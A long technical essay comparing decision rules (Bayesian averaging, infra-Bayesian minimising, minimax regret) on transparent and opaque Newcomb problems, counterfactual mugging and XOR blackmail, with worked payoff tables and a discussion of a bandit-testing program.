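The averaging agent chooses F1E2. The minimising agent is indifferent between F1E2 and F2E2, because either might earn only $1,000. This tie comes from the always-empty hypothesis, under which any agent that takes both boxes when it sees an empty one gets $1,000. With hard-coded predictions, the same tie came from a wrong prediction that the agent could not expose.

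If the agent drops always-empty from its set, F1E2 guarantees $1,000,000 and F2E2 guarantees only $1,000, so the agent takes one box. This is odd, because always-empty pays the same under both policies and so gives no reason to prefer either. Its payoffs cancel when the policies' averages are compared, but including it makes both minimums $1,000, even though the policies differ by $999,000 under the accurate predictor.

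The agent can escape the tie without ruling out always-empty. If it limits the weight on always-empty to at most 0.99, F1E2 guarantees $10,990 and F2E2 guarantees $1,000. The tie arises only if the agent allows a weight of 1 on always-empty.

With an opaque box, the same ignorance makes the minimising agent strictly prefer taking both boxes. The lowest payoff is $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, even though one-boxing averages $750,000 and two-boxing averages $251,000. Capping the weight on always-empty at any value below 0.999 makes the minimising agent take one box here too.

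### Regret

If a hypothesis is true, an agent's regret under it is the most the agent could have earned minus what it earns. Under the minimax regret rule, the agent chooses the option whose largest regret across the hypotheses is smallest. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, credit the rule to Niehans and Savage.

F1E2 has a regret of $1,000 under always-fill and none under the other two predictors. F2E2 has a regret of $999,000 under the accurate predictor and none under the other two. Minimax regret therefore breaks the tie in favour of one-boxing when the box is full. F1E1's largest regret is also $1,000, but F1E2 dominates it. In the opaque version, the largest regrets are again $1,000 for one-boxing and $999,000 for two-boxing, so the minimax-regret agent takes one box, while the agent that minimises over payoffs takes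 two.

For a single probability distribution, minimising expected regret and maximising expected utility rank options the same way, because the best payoff under each hypothesis doesn't depend on which option the agent picks. The two rules can rank options differently only when the agent has a set of distributions. In Halpern and Leung's running example, a baker's robot falls downstairs with 1,000 cupcakes and breaks either one or ten of them. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten.

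| Act | One broken | Ten broken | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check first | 5,001 | −4,999 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

A robot that maximises its lowest payoff goes back, and one that minimises regret checks. A Bayesian robot checks if it thinks one broken cupcake and ten broken cupcakes are equally likely, goes back if it gives ten a probability of 0.51, and continues if it gives one a probability of 0.51. Halpern and Leung say that having no idea which hypothesis is true is very different from believing them equally likely. If a robot with no idea treats the hypotheses as equally likely, a change of one percentage point would change its choice.

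Minimising regret also has a drawback, because regret depends on which options are available. Suppose the agent in front of the transparent boxes can, instead of playing, take a bet that pays $2,500,000 if the organisers always fill the box and loses $1,000,000 otherwise. Under always-fill, the regret of F1E2 rises to $1,500,000 and that of F2E2 to $1,499,000, and these are now their largest regrets. The bet's largest regret is $2,000,000. The agent therefore refuses the bet, but the offer makes it switch from F1E2 to F2E2. An agent that averages, or that minimises over payoffs, would never change its ranking of two policies because a third became available. Defenders of infra-Bayesianism also object that regret suits learning agents badly, since in problems with several steps an agent may need impractically many observations to keep it low.

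Halpern and Leung propose a compromise between regret and averaging. They give each distribution a weight between 0 and 1, with the largest weight equal to 1. They then multiply the expected regret under each distribution by its weight and minimise the largest result. This is ordinary minimax expected regret if all the weights are 1, and it is the same as maximising expected utility if the set contains only one distribution.

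We can apply this rule to the three predictors. Let α and φ be the weights on accurate and always-fill. The largest weighted regret is φK for F1E2 and α(M − K) for F2E2, so F1E2 is better when

α/φ > K/(M − K) = 1/999

Averaging over predictors gave the same threshold. The two rules agree because each of these policies has regret under only one predictor, and the sum and maximum of a single term are equal. In the opaque version, one-boxing has a regret of K under both inattentive predictors. Averaging adds the two predictors' weights, while weighted regret uses only the larger, so the thresholds can differ by at most a factor of two.

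The agent can also use the weights to learn. After each observation, it multiplies each distribution's weight by the probability that distribution gave to the observation, then rescales the weights. Like a Bayesian, an agent looking at a full box still has to assume a policy before it can update.

### A predictor of unknown accuracy

A critic might say that the minimising agent's trouble comes from including always-empty, which is an extreme hypothesis. A milder case has an opaque box and one predictor, whose accuracy R the agent knows only to be between a minimum R₁ and a maximum R₂.

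One-boxing is worth RM, so its worst case is R₁M. Two-boxing is worth (1 − R)M + K, which is lowest when the predictor is most accurate, so its worst case is (1 − R₂)M + K. An agent that chooses between these two acts by their worst cases takes one box when

R₁ + R₂ > 1 + K/M = 1.001

A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the same range expects an accuracy of (R₁ + R₂)/2 and takes one box when that exceeds 0.5005, which is also the minimising agent's condition. If accuracy lies between 0.4 and 0.9, the minimising agent compares $400,000 for one box with $101,000 for two, and the Bayesian compares $650,000 with $351,000, so both favour one box by $299,000.

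Averaging and minimising agree here because the payoffs give each act a range of values of the same width, (R₂ − R₁)M, as R varies. The act with the higher minimum therefore also has the higher midpoint. Minimax regret gives the same condition. So in this problem, an agent that knows only the limits of R and can't randomise will choose the same act if it uses a uniform prior as it would under either of the other two rules.

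The two rules lead to different choices when the agent does know more. Suppose the predictor's accuracy is either 0.2 or 0.9, with probability 0.7 on 0.2. The expected accuracy is 0.41, so the Bayesian agent values one-boxing at $410,000 and two-boxing at $591,000, and takes both boxes. If the minimising agent discards the weights, its worst-case expected payoff is $200,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so it takes one box.

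Which agent does better depends on where the 0.7 weight came from. If the organisers draw the predictor at random from ten, seven of them contrary, the minimising agent needlessly gives up an average of $181,000 a round. It could have put those odds into its credal set and made the same choice as the Bayesian. If the 0.7 is a guess, the Bayesian's choice is less secure than the $181,000 difference suggests, because lowering the weight to 0.57 would lead it to take one box.

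### Choosing at random

Suppose the agent can also toss a biased coin and take one box with probability p, and that the predictor is still right with probability R whichever way the coin lands. The agent's expected payoff is

V(p, R) = pRM + (1 − p)[(1 − R)M + K]

With a fair coin, the predictor's accuracy R cancels out and the agent expects (M + K)/2, or $500,500. If R can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, this is more than one-boxing's lowest expected payoff of $400,000, so the minimising agent tosses the coin. The coin hedges because a mistake by the predictor costs a one-boxer $1,000,000 and gains a two-boxer the same amount. A coin biased towards one-boxing does worse than a fair one if R is 0.4, and a coin biased towards two-boxing does worse if R is 0.9.

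A Bayesian gains nothing by tossing the coin. Once it has averaged over R, its expected payoff is linear in p, so either p = 0 or p = 1 does at least as well as any value in between. If the prior gives the predictor an expected accuracy of m, the Bayesian can expect the larger of mM and (1 − m)M + K. This maximum is smallest when the two are equal, at m = 0.5005. Both acts are then worth $500,500, so the Bayesian is willing to toss. A prior that minimises the Bayesian's best expected payoff in this way is called a least favourable prior.

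The best guarantee and the Bayesian's lowest value are the same number because of the minimax theorem, first proved by John von Neumann in 1928:

max over p of min over P of E_P V(p, R) = min over P of max over p of E_P V(p, R)

Here P ranges over the distributions for R. On the left, the agent chooses p and then faces the worst distribution for that p. On the right, the worst distribution is set first and the agent chooses p in response. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis*, state the version for a finite number of hypotheses, which also guarantees that a least favourable prior exists. We can treat our interval as finite here because the worst accuracy is always 0.4 or 0.9.

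*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* uses a variant of the theorem to find the distribution against which the best reply does least well, and then looks for the cautious choice among the best replies to that distribution. With the coin, this method doesn't narrow the search, because every p is a best reply to an expected accuracy of 0.5005. The least favourable prior therefore explains why the agent may toss a coin, but it allows a coin of any bias, and only the guarantee requires a fair one.

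### When the theorem fails

If the agent cannot randomise, the best guarantee falls to $400,000, while a Bayesian with any prior over this range can still expect at least $500,500.

The theorem can also fail when there are infinitely many hypotheses, even if the agent can randomise. In a counterexample that Duanmu and colleagues take from Ferguson, the agent and an opponent each name a fraction from the list 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the smaller fraction wins. An agent that knows the opponent's distribution can name a fraction small enough to win almost every time, and so can an opponent that knows the agent's. Whoever moves second therefore has the advantage, so the order of the maximum and the minimum matters a great deal. Conditions such as a compact set of hypotheses with continuous payoffs exclude this case. Duanmu and colleagues also prove a version without such conditions, in which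 priors may assign infinitesimal probabilities.

The theorem can also fail to apply to Newcomb's problem, because it assumes that the value of a mixture is the mixture of the values, which is true of V(p, R) but not of every predictor. Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty if the agent randomises, so an agent that tosses a coin gets at most K. The best guarantee then returns to $400,000, although a Bayesian that picks an act without randomising can still expect $500,500 or more. A predictor that responds to the whole policy can therefore make minimising and averaging differ even when there are finitely many hypotheses and the agent can randomise.

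The value of the coin also depends on who moves first. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) describes minimising as a game in which the agent picks a rule and an adversarial Nature picks a prior, an idea that goes back to Abraham Wald. The usual assumption is that Nature must choose before it learns how the agent's coin lands. If Nature could wait, it would set the accuracy to 0.4 for a one-boxer and 0.9 for a two-boxer. The fair coin would then guarantee only $250,500, and the agent would do better to take one box. An agent should assume that Nature can wait if it thinks the predictor may be less accurate for one-boxers than for two-boxers. The coin guarantees $500,500 only if the accuracy is the same for both.

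The same picture explains the reversal in the urn problem, where the agent planned to guess black and then guessed red on learning that the ball wasn't yellow. If the agent chooses a whole plan in advance, Nature has to choose the urn's contents without knowing what the agent will learn. If the agent updates each distribution separately and minimises again, Nature in effect gets to choose the urn's contents again after the announcement.

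### What the least favourable prior means

If a cautious choice is always the best reply to some prior, minimising may look like Bayesian reasoning with a pessimistic prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) shows that when a least favourable prior exists, a rule that minimises the worst loss or the worst regret is the Bayesian best reply to that prior. The rule's prescription is still the best reply after the agent updates the prior on what it observes.

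In the urn, for example, one least favourable prior has at least half of the 60 uncertain balls black. If the agent thinks 45 are black and 15 yellow, guessing black is worth $200 before the draw. After it learns the ball is not yellow, the chance of black is 45/75, and guessing black is still better. So an agent that updated this one distribution, instead of the whole set, would keep to its plan.

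But a Bayesian's prior describes the agent's beliefs and stays the same for every decision, whereas a least favourable prior depends on the decision problem. If the transparent box held $100,000 instead of $1,000, the least favourable expected accuracy would rise from 0.5005 to 0.55, even though the extra money gives the agent no reason to believe the predictor is more accurate.

The least favourable prior also depends on whether the agent guards against the lowest payoff or the largest regret. For the lowest payoff, any prior with a mean accuracy of 0.5005 is least favourable, including certainty that the accuracy is exactly 0.5005. Certainty is not least favourable for regret, because an agent that knew the accuracy would have nothing to regret. The least favourable prior for regret keeps the same mean but spreads the probability as widely as possible, with 0.799 on an accuracy of 0.4 and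 0.201 on an accuracy of 0.9. An agent that minimises its largest expected regret takes one box with probability 0.799, compared with 0.5 for an agent that minimises over payoffs. A Bayesian with this prior would be indifferent between those two probabilities.

Lim and Park still suggest using the prior to ask whether it would be reasonable for an agent to act, after seeing the evidence, as if the updated prior described its uncertainty. In the three-predictor problem with a transparent box, an agent that minimises over payoffs cannot apply this test, because its least favourable prior is certain that the box is always empty and cannot be updated on seeing a full one. For regret, the prior has weights of 0.001 on accurate and 0.999 on always-fill, exactly at the threshold of 1/999. If the accurate predictor can foresee which policy a random draw will select, the agent that minimises regret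 chooses F1E2 with probability 0.999 and F2E2 otherwise. These probabilities look less strange as a policy than as a belief, since few people would say they were 99.9 per cent sure the organisers fill the box for everyone merely because they wanted to limit their regret.

### Putting weights on hard-coded predictions

In the hypotheses so far, the box depends on the agent's policy. Infra-Bayesianism instead uses hard-coded predictions, which make the box independent of the policy. With these predictions, F1E2 and F2E2 tied at $1,000 under the full-box rule. An agent could keep those four environments and average over them.

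Suppose it gives each of the four predictions a weight of 1/4, drops any case in which its act would contradict the prediction, and rescales the remaining weights. F1E2 survives under three predictions. Two of them fill the box and the third, F2E2, leaves it empty. Its value is

(1,000,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000)/3 = $667,000

F1E1 is worth about $666,667. F2E2 survives only when the predictor expects it, and is worth $1,000. F2E1 is worth nothing. The agent takes one box when it sees that the box is full.

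The result does not depend on the weights being equal. F1E2 earns at least $1,000 in every surviving case, and it earns $1,000,000 if the predictor expects either policy that takes one box when the box is full. Any positive weight on those predictions breaks the tie. The tie remains for the minimising agent because its set includes the distribution that gives those predictions zero weight.

The rescaling is essential, however, because without it a contradiction counts as zero, and the agent's choice can then depend on whether it records payoffs or losses. With payoffs in dollars, F1E2 still averages more than F2E2, $500,250 against $250. If the agent instead records the same outcomes as losses relative to the best possible payoff of $1,001,000, a contradiction counts as a loss of zero, which is as good as the best outcome. The average loss is then $250,500 for F1E2 and $250,000 for F2E2,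 so the agent prefers F2E2 because that policy contradicts more of the predictions. With rescaling, the average losses are $334,000 for F1E2 and $1,000,000 for F2E2, and the agent prefers F1E2.

Rescaling makes the weights conditional on the policy, as an evidential agent's weights are. The agent also has to assign a probability to the predictor expecting each policy. If it thinks the predictor is accurate, these probabilities are close to a forecast of its own behaviour, which minimising was supposed to make unnecessary. The average ranks the policies correctly, but its $667,000 estimate for F1E2 is below the $1,000,000 that F1E2 earns from an accurate predictor, because it gives a one-third probability to a mistake that such a predictor would never make.

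### Averaging over sets

An agent doesn't have to choose between the two rules. It can group its hypotheses into sets, put prior weights on the sets, and minimise within each one:

V(π) = Σ wᵢ min E_P(U | π), over all P in Cᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight on the set Cᵢ. The agent is an ordinary Bayesian if every set contains a single distribution, and a pure minimiser if there is only one set. Infra-Bayesian agents can use anything between these two cases.

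When the three predictors have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the value of each policy depends on which predictors the agent groups together. A set of two gets the sum of their weights, and the agent assumes it faces whichever of the two is worse for the policy.

| Predictors in the same set | F1E2 | F2E2 | Choice on a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750,250 | 251,000 | One box |
| Accurate and always-fill | 750,250 | 1,000 | One box |
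| Always-fill and always-empty | 500,500 | 1,000 | One box |
| Accurate and always-empty | 250,750 | 251,000 | Both boxes |
| All three | 1,000 | 1,000 | Tie |

The fourth row shows the risk of putting the accurate predictor in a set with always-empty. F1E2 beats F2E2 only under the accurate predictor, and this advantage disappears because each policy's worst case in that set is $1,000. Only always-fill then distinguishes the two policies, and taking both boxes pays K more there, so the agent takes both for an expected gain of $250. It gives up as much as $749,250 if the whole 0.75 belongs to the accurate predictor, a choice that an agent using minimax regret would not make.

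Grouping the hypotheses can also help. Always-empty caused a tie when all three predictors were in one set. In a set of its own, with a weight of 0.25, it adds $250 to the value of both policies and doesn't affect the choice. The same is true of any hypothesis under which every policy earns the same amount, such as the hypothesis that a meteor is about to destroy the boxes.

How well the nested rule works therefore depends on the grouping. An agent should put hypotheses in the same set when it has no grounds for weighting them against each other, and in separate sets when it does. If the agent in the fourth row knows that always-fill has a weight of 0.25 but knows nothing about how the remaining weight is divided, it has followed this advice exactly and still takes both boxes.

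### An infra-Bayesian program

Aryal and colleagues tested the combination of averaging and minimising in practice with a program that appeared in May 2026. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It lists candidate policies, including randomised ones, computes the lowest expected reward of each over the program's set of distributions, and picks the policy for which this is highest. It then draws an act from that policy and updates by the rule that carries forward the value of unseen branches. Because this update is linear, the program only needs to store the corners of the set.

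As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the minimising agent a single distribution, so that it had nothing to minimise over, and ran it beside a Bayesian agent on four gambling machines with two arms each. With the same random seeds, the two agents' results were identical, as expected.

The claim that the infra-Bayesian agent outperforms classical ones rests partly on a test with a machine whose arms pay out with probabilities of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8. An agent that always pulls the second arm can lose at most 0.3 a round compared with the better arm, while one that always pulls the first can lose 0.5. The classical agents had priors that put all their probability on one corner of the range. A uniform prior would have matched the infra-Bayesian agent, because the two ranges have the same width. The experiment therefore shows only that an agent with a bad prior can do worse than one with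 no prior.

A second machine is a better test because each choice has a real downside. One arm pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent averages over which arm is better but minimises over whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents put a prior probability on the risky world. The results below are for the Bayesian agent that always pulls the arm it currently rates higher.

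| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median total regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.5% |

A Bayesian with the right prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in the mostly risky worlds and far better in the mostly safe ones. A Bayesian that gave the risky world a probability of 0.01, when the true probability was 0.99, did disastrously. Thompson sampling, which picks arms by drawing at random from the agent's beliefs, hardly helped, with a median of 595.2. Aryal and colleagues report the infra-Bayesian agent's loss in the safe worlds and attribute it to the agent's caution.

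Their figures also suggest how wrong the prior has to be for minimising to help. The figures are consistent with a trap that springs on 1 per cent of pulls. Each pull of the trapped arm then loses 9.6 on average, while avoiding the better arm in a safe world gives up 0.4. An agent that knows which arm gives more reward should therefore avoid that arm whenever the probability of a risky world is above 0.04. On this reading, a Bayesian who assigns a prior of 0.05 to a risky world would start out as cautiously as the infra-Bayesian agent, even if the true probability were 0.99. Minimising protects an agent whose prior is confident and mistaken, but it adds little if the prior gives disaster some probability, because the size of the possible loss already makes the agent careful.

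### Does minimising do any work in the Newcomb test?

In the program's Newcomb test, the prizes were $10 and $1, and the predictor read the agent's policy. If the policy takes one box with probability p and the accuracy is R, it predicts one-boxing with probability p(2R − 1) + (1 − R). The expected payoff is then

10[p(2R − 1) + (1 − R)] + (1 − p)

This rises with p when 10(2R − 1) is greater than 1, which gives the threshold of 0.55 at which the program switched to one-boxing. The calculation contains no minimum, because an agent that knows R and the payoffs has only one member in its set for each policy. Aryal and colleagues note that with a single member their rule reduces to ordinary expected value. The model is also never updated, so neither distinguishing feature of infra-Bayesianism affects the result.

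A Bayesian agent that averages over predictors would have done equally well in this test, so "classical" here has to mean an agent that evaluates each act while holding the prediction fixed.

Many standard learning programs learn a value for each act and come to prefer the act with the highest value. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proved that an agent of this kind that keeps exploring can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one that selects only acts that are the best available given that the agent has that policy. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p earns 10p on average from one-boxing and 10p + 5 from two-boxing. Two-boxing is better by 5 at every p, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. An agent that settles on two-boxing earns 5 a round, while one that always took one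 box would earn 10.

This supports the claim about classical agents better than the Newcomb test does, but it depends on how the predictor works. Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor foresees the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary one in which rewards depend only on acts. A standard learner would then learn to one-box, because one-boxing pays more. When standard learners do fail, it is because they value acts one at a time, and an agent can correct that without considering the worst case.

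Minimising could change the agent's choice if the agent didn't know the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the accuracy R could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, with the same prizes. One-boxing would guarantee an expected $5, two-boxing $2 and tossing a fair coin $5.50, so an infra-Bayesian agent should toss the coin, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior should take one box for an expected $7. Aryal and colleagues did not report such a test. They did test a coordination game and Death in Damascus, in which a traveller tries to avoid Death, who can predict where he will go, but they reported no run on Transparent Newcomb. That problem would test the method harder because of the tie under the full-box rule.

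## Three similar problems: the empty-box rule, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail

A rule that does well in one version of Newcomb's problem may do so because of the details of that version. The three problems below change what the predictor responds to or what the agent stands to lose, and rules that have agreed so far make different choices in them.

### The empty-box rule

Both boxes are transparent, as before, but the predictor now considers what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty. It leaves the box empty if and only if the agent would then take both boxes. Otherwise it puts M in the box. The payoffs in dollars, with averages for weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, are:

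| Policy | Accurate | Always-fill | Always-empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1E1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 750,000 |
| F1E2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 250,750 |
| F2E1 | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 | 0 | 750,750 |
| F2E2 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 251,000 |

F2E1, the contrary agent's policy, earned nothing from an accurate predictor under the full-box rule, but here it earns $1,001,000. The agent would take one box if the large box were empty, so the predictor fills it, and the agent then takes both.

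F2E1 dominates F1E1, and F2E2 dominates F1E2. F2E1 earns M more than F2E2 under the accurate predictor and K less under always-empty, so its average payoff is higher when aM > eK, that is, when a/e is greater than 1/1,000. Always-fill does not affect this comparison, just as always-empty did not affect the one under the full-box rule.

An agent that minimises over all three predictors chooses F2E2, because its lowest payoff is $1,000 and F2E1's is $0. It would choose F2E1 if it capped the weight on always-empty at 0.999. Minimax regret also favours F2E1, whose largest regret is $1,000, compared with $1,000,000 for F2E2. If the agent knows that the predictor is accurate, hard-coded predictions with an infinite reward lead it to choose F2E1 without a tie. This is because an agent wrongly predicted to two-box sees an empty box and can prove the prediction wrong by taking only that box.

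Agents that choose act by act take both boxes whatever they see, so they get only $1,000 if the predictor is accurate. An agent with F2E1 leaves $1,000 beside an empty box only when the predictor has ignored its policy, so it never has to do this with an accurate predictor. Leaving the $1,000 there may still seem even stranger than leaving it beside a million.

An agent might also be unsure which of the two rules an accurate predictor follows. If the rules are equally likely, F1E2 and F2E1 each average $500,500 and F2E2 earns $1,000, but F1E1 earns $1,000,000 under both rules. F1E1 therefore has the highest average and the highest minimum, even though it is dominated under each rule alone once always-empty is possible.

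### Counterfactual mugging

An honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor asks for the money. The problem comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which swaps heads and tails.

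Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Now suppose the agent gives the accurate predictor a weight of only *a*, and the rest goes to a mugger who asks for money on heads but never gives any on tails. Paying is then worth

5,000a − 50

which is positive when *a* exceeds 0.01. Adding a mugger who rewards everybody on tails doesn't change the threshold, since both policies collect that reward.

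An agent that averages over joint states after the toss considers only heads. Paying then costs $100 whether or not the mugger is accurate, so the agent refuses with either fixed or act-conditioned weights. A minimising agent also refuses if its credal set includes certainty that the mugger never rewards, because paying could then lose $50 on average. It pays if every distribution in the set gives the accurate mugger a weight above 0.01. Minimax regret favours paying, because the largest expected regret is $50 for paying and $4,950 for refusing.

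A commenter on Nesov's post invented an opposite predictor, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay. If the agent meets No-mega with probability *p* and the mugger otherwise, paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p. The agent should plan to pay when *p* is below about 0.33. (Another commenter arrived at 9/29, or 0.31, by entering the $100 as though it were $1,000.)

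### Is the expectation before the toss the right standard?

Paying is the best policy if the agent judges policies by their expected payoff before the toss. Nesov left open whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning. He also ruled out two easy reasons for paying by stipulating that the agent will never meet the predictor again and that the coin lands the same way in nearly every quantum branch, so there is hardly any other version of the agent to collect the $10,000.

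*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defends choosing by policy. An agent that chooses a policy can always pick one that responds to each observation as a conditioning agent would, but a conditioning agent can't always imitate the best policy. The policy-chooser therefore does at least as well, if success is measured by the expectation before the observation. After the coin lands heads, however, everyone who pays is $100 poorer than everyone who refuses, so the argument assumes the disputed claim that success should be measured before the observation.

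The argument is stronger for someone building an agent, the case Soares and Fallenstein have in mind. The builder does choose before the toss, and would want an agent that pays. A causal theorist can accept this, as they can with promises made before the prediction, and still call the payment itself a mistake.

A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the policy standard look less exotic. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating his true belief. If Alice draws a Low card, she would like to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob will take a hidden card to be High, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a High card, an average loss of 50 cents per game. If she never shows a card and Bob knows this, he says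 1/2 every time and she loses only 25 cents. *Embedded Agency* treats the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, although nobody in the game announces a prediction about what Alice will do.

Commenters on Nesov's post also tried an everyday version. A friend spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery, picks the losing one, and asks for the money back. One commenter would repay him. Others replied that the friendship gives you a separate reason to pay, and that the story doesn't say whether he would have withheld the winnings from someone unwilling to repay him. Without that condition, the prize doesn't depend on your willingness to pay, and that dependence is what makes paying worthwhile in the mugging.

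Even someone who accepts the policy standard has to say which prior to use. The commenters disagreed about whether No-mega still matters once the ordinary mugger has appeared. One said that No-mega's probability was now negligible, and another said that an updateless agent isn't supposed to use the mugger's appearance as evidence. A third replied that the agent should do what its past self would have committed to do in this situation, and that its past self should have thought a lone mugger more likely than one with No-mega watching. The third commenter may be right about the odds, but the argument relies on the past self's prior without justifying that choice of prior.

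Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe one answer, Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which tells agents roughly to do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to do at the beginning of their lives. This specifies a time but not what the agent should know at that time. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi and asks for money if the digit is odd. An agent that could calculate the digit from the start would never have wanted to bind itself to pay. The policy standard recommends paying only if the plan is evaluated without knowing the digit, and the agent may never have lacked that knowledge.

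A causal agent can sometimes reach the best advance policy without adopting this standard. If an accurate predictor works by simulation, an agent that hears the request might be the simulated one, and for thirders the threshold for paying is again 0.01. But Cooper and colleagues give an example where this approach fails if the agent can't randomise. The best plan in that example is to leave two boxes alone, but if a causal agent gives some credence to being real, it prefers to take one of them, whatever it expected itself to do.

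### XOR blackmail

An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. Suppose the chance is 1 per cent. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter. It sends the letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. The letter explains all this. ("XOR" is the logician's term for exactly one of two statements being true.)

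In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name "XOR blackmail" because the problem isn't what people normally understand as blackmail. The letter contains no threat, and the predictor did not put the termites in the house.

If the agent's policy is to pay, it receives the letter only when there are no termites. It loses $1,000 in 99 per cent of cases and $1,000,000 in the other 1 per cent, for an expected loss of $10,990. If its policy is to refuse, it receives the letter only when there are termites, and its expected loss is $10,000, which is $990 less than if it pays.

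An agent with act-conditioned weights pays. Once it has the letter, paying means it certainly has no termites and refusing means it certainly has them, so it compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. Paying gives the agent good news but doesn't change whether it has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that noticing one's own desires, the usual evidential response to the smoking lesion, doesn't help here. The agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge, and even if it already knows it will pay.

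The problem comes from Soares and Fallenstein, whose version uses larger sums. Their agent trades shares, faces a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and receives a demand for $100 million. A policy of paying has an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for a policy of refusing.

Uncertainty about the predictor doesn't make paying more attractive. If the sender might mail the letter to everybody, a payer's expected loss under that hypothesis is $11,000, still more than a refuser's $10,000. Averaging over predictors, minimising over them and minimax regret therefore all lead to refusal. If the agent is unsure of the termite risk and its credal set includes a probability of 1, both policies have the same lowest payoff, as in the earlier ties. Capping the probability of termites anywhere below 1 breaks the tie in favour of refusing.

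### Why fixed weights succeed here and fail in Newcomb's problem

In both Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail, the agent can give up $1,000 to perform an act that is correlated with a much better state of the world. An agent with fixed weights ignores the correlation and keeps the money. This is a mistake in Newcomb's problem with an accurate predictor, because the policy determines whether the million is in the box. In XOR blackmail, the policy affects whether the letter arrives, which is harmless, but not whether there are termites, so the agent loses nothing by holding the probability of termites fixed.

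A causal agent can still be wrong about the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking one that has termites what would have happened if it had paid. It answers that it would still have received the letter and had termites, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. A functional agent answers that the letter would not have come. Both agents refuse to pay, because neither thinks paying would have got rid of the termites.

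We can test this explanation by changing the predictor. Suppose it sends the letter to everybody and puts termites in the house of anyone it expects to refuse to pay. The agent's policy now determines whether its house has termites, so a policy of paying loses $1,000 and a policy of refusing loses $1,000,000. An agent with fixed weights still refuses, because the termites are already either there or not when it reads the letter.

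*New paper* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, says that evidential decision theory succeeds in the dilemmas where causal decision theory fails, but fails in XOR blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute these failures to evidential agents respecting too many correlations and causal agents respecting too few.

Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports the complaint that evidential agents manage the news, but they prefer a case with no outside predictor. A prisoner's captors toss a coin to decide whether to free him or torture him. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red or green. It is green with 90 per cent probability if he will go free, and red with 90 per cent probability if he won't. If he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is also red. His captors then erase his memory, and he knows that he always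 makes the same choice.

If the prisoner doesn't pay, a red light makes him 90 per cent sure that he will be tortured. If he pays, he may be in the second round after a green light in the first, so the red light is weaker evidence that he will be tortured. An evidential agent therefore pays to make the signal less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this depends on a disputed view of how to update when one doesn't know which round it is. XOR blackmail doesn't depend on that view, although it requires a very unusual letter-writer.

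### What updating leaves out

An agent that starts with weights computed from its policy can still go wrong when it updates, as it did on seeing a full box. The table shows the two steps of that update separately, first discarding branches and then dividing. Values are in dollars. The weights for the boxes are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the predictor in the other two problems is accurate.

| Observation | Options | Whole policy | Surviving branches | After division |
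|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full box, full-box rule | F1E2 / F2E2 | 750,250 / 251,000 | 750,000 / 250,250 | 1,000,000 / 1,001,000 |
| Empty box, empty-box rule | F2E1 / F2E2 | 750,750 / 251,000 | 0 / 750 | 0 / 1,000 |
| Heads | Pay / refuse | 4,950 / 0 | −50 / 0 | −100 / 0 |
| Letter | Pay / refuse | −10,990 / −10,000 | −990 / −10,000 | −1,000 / −1,000,000 |

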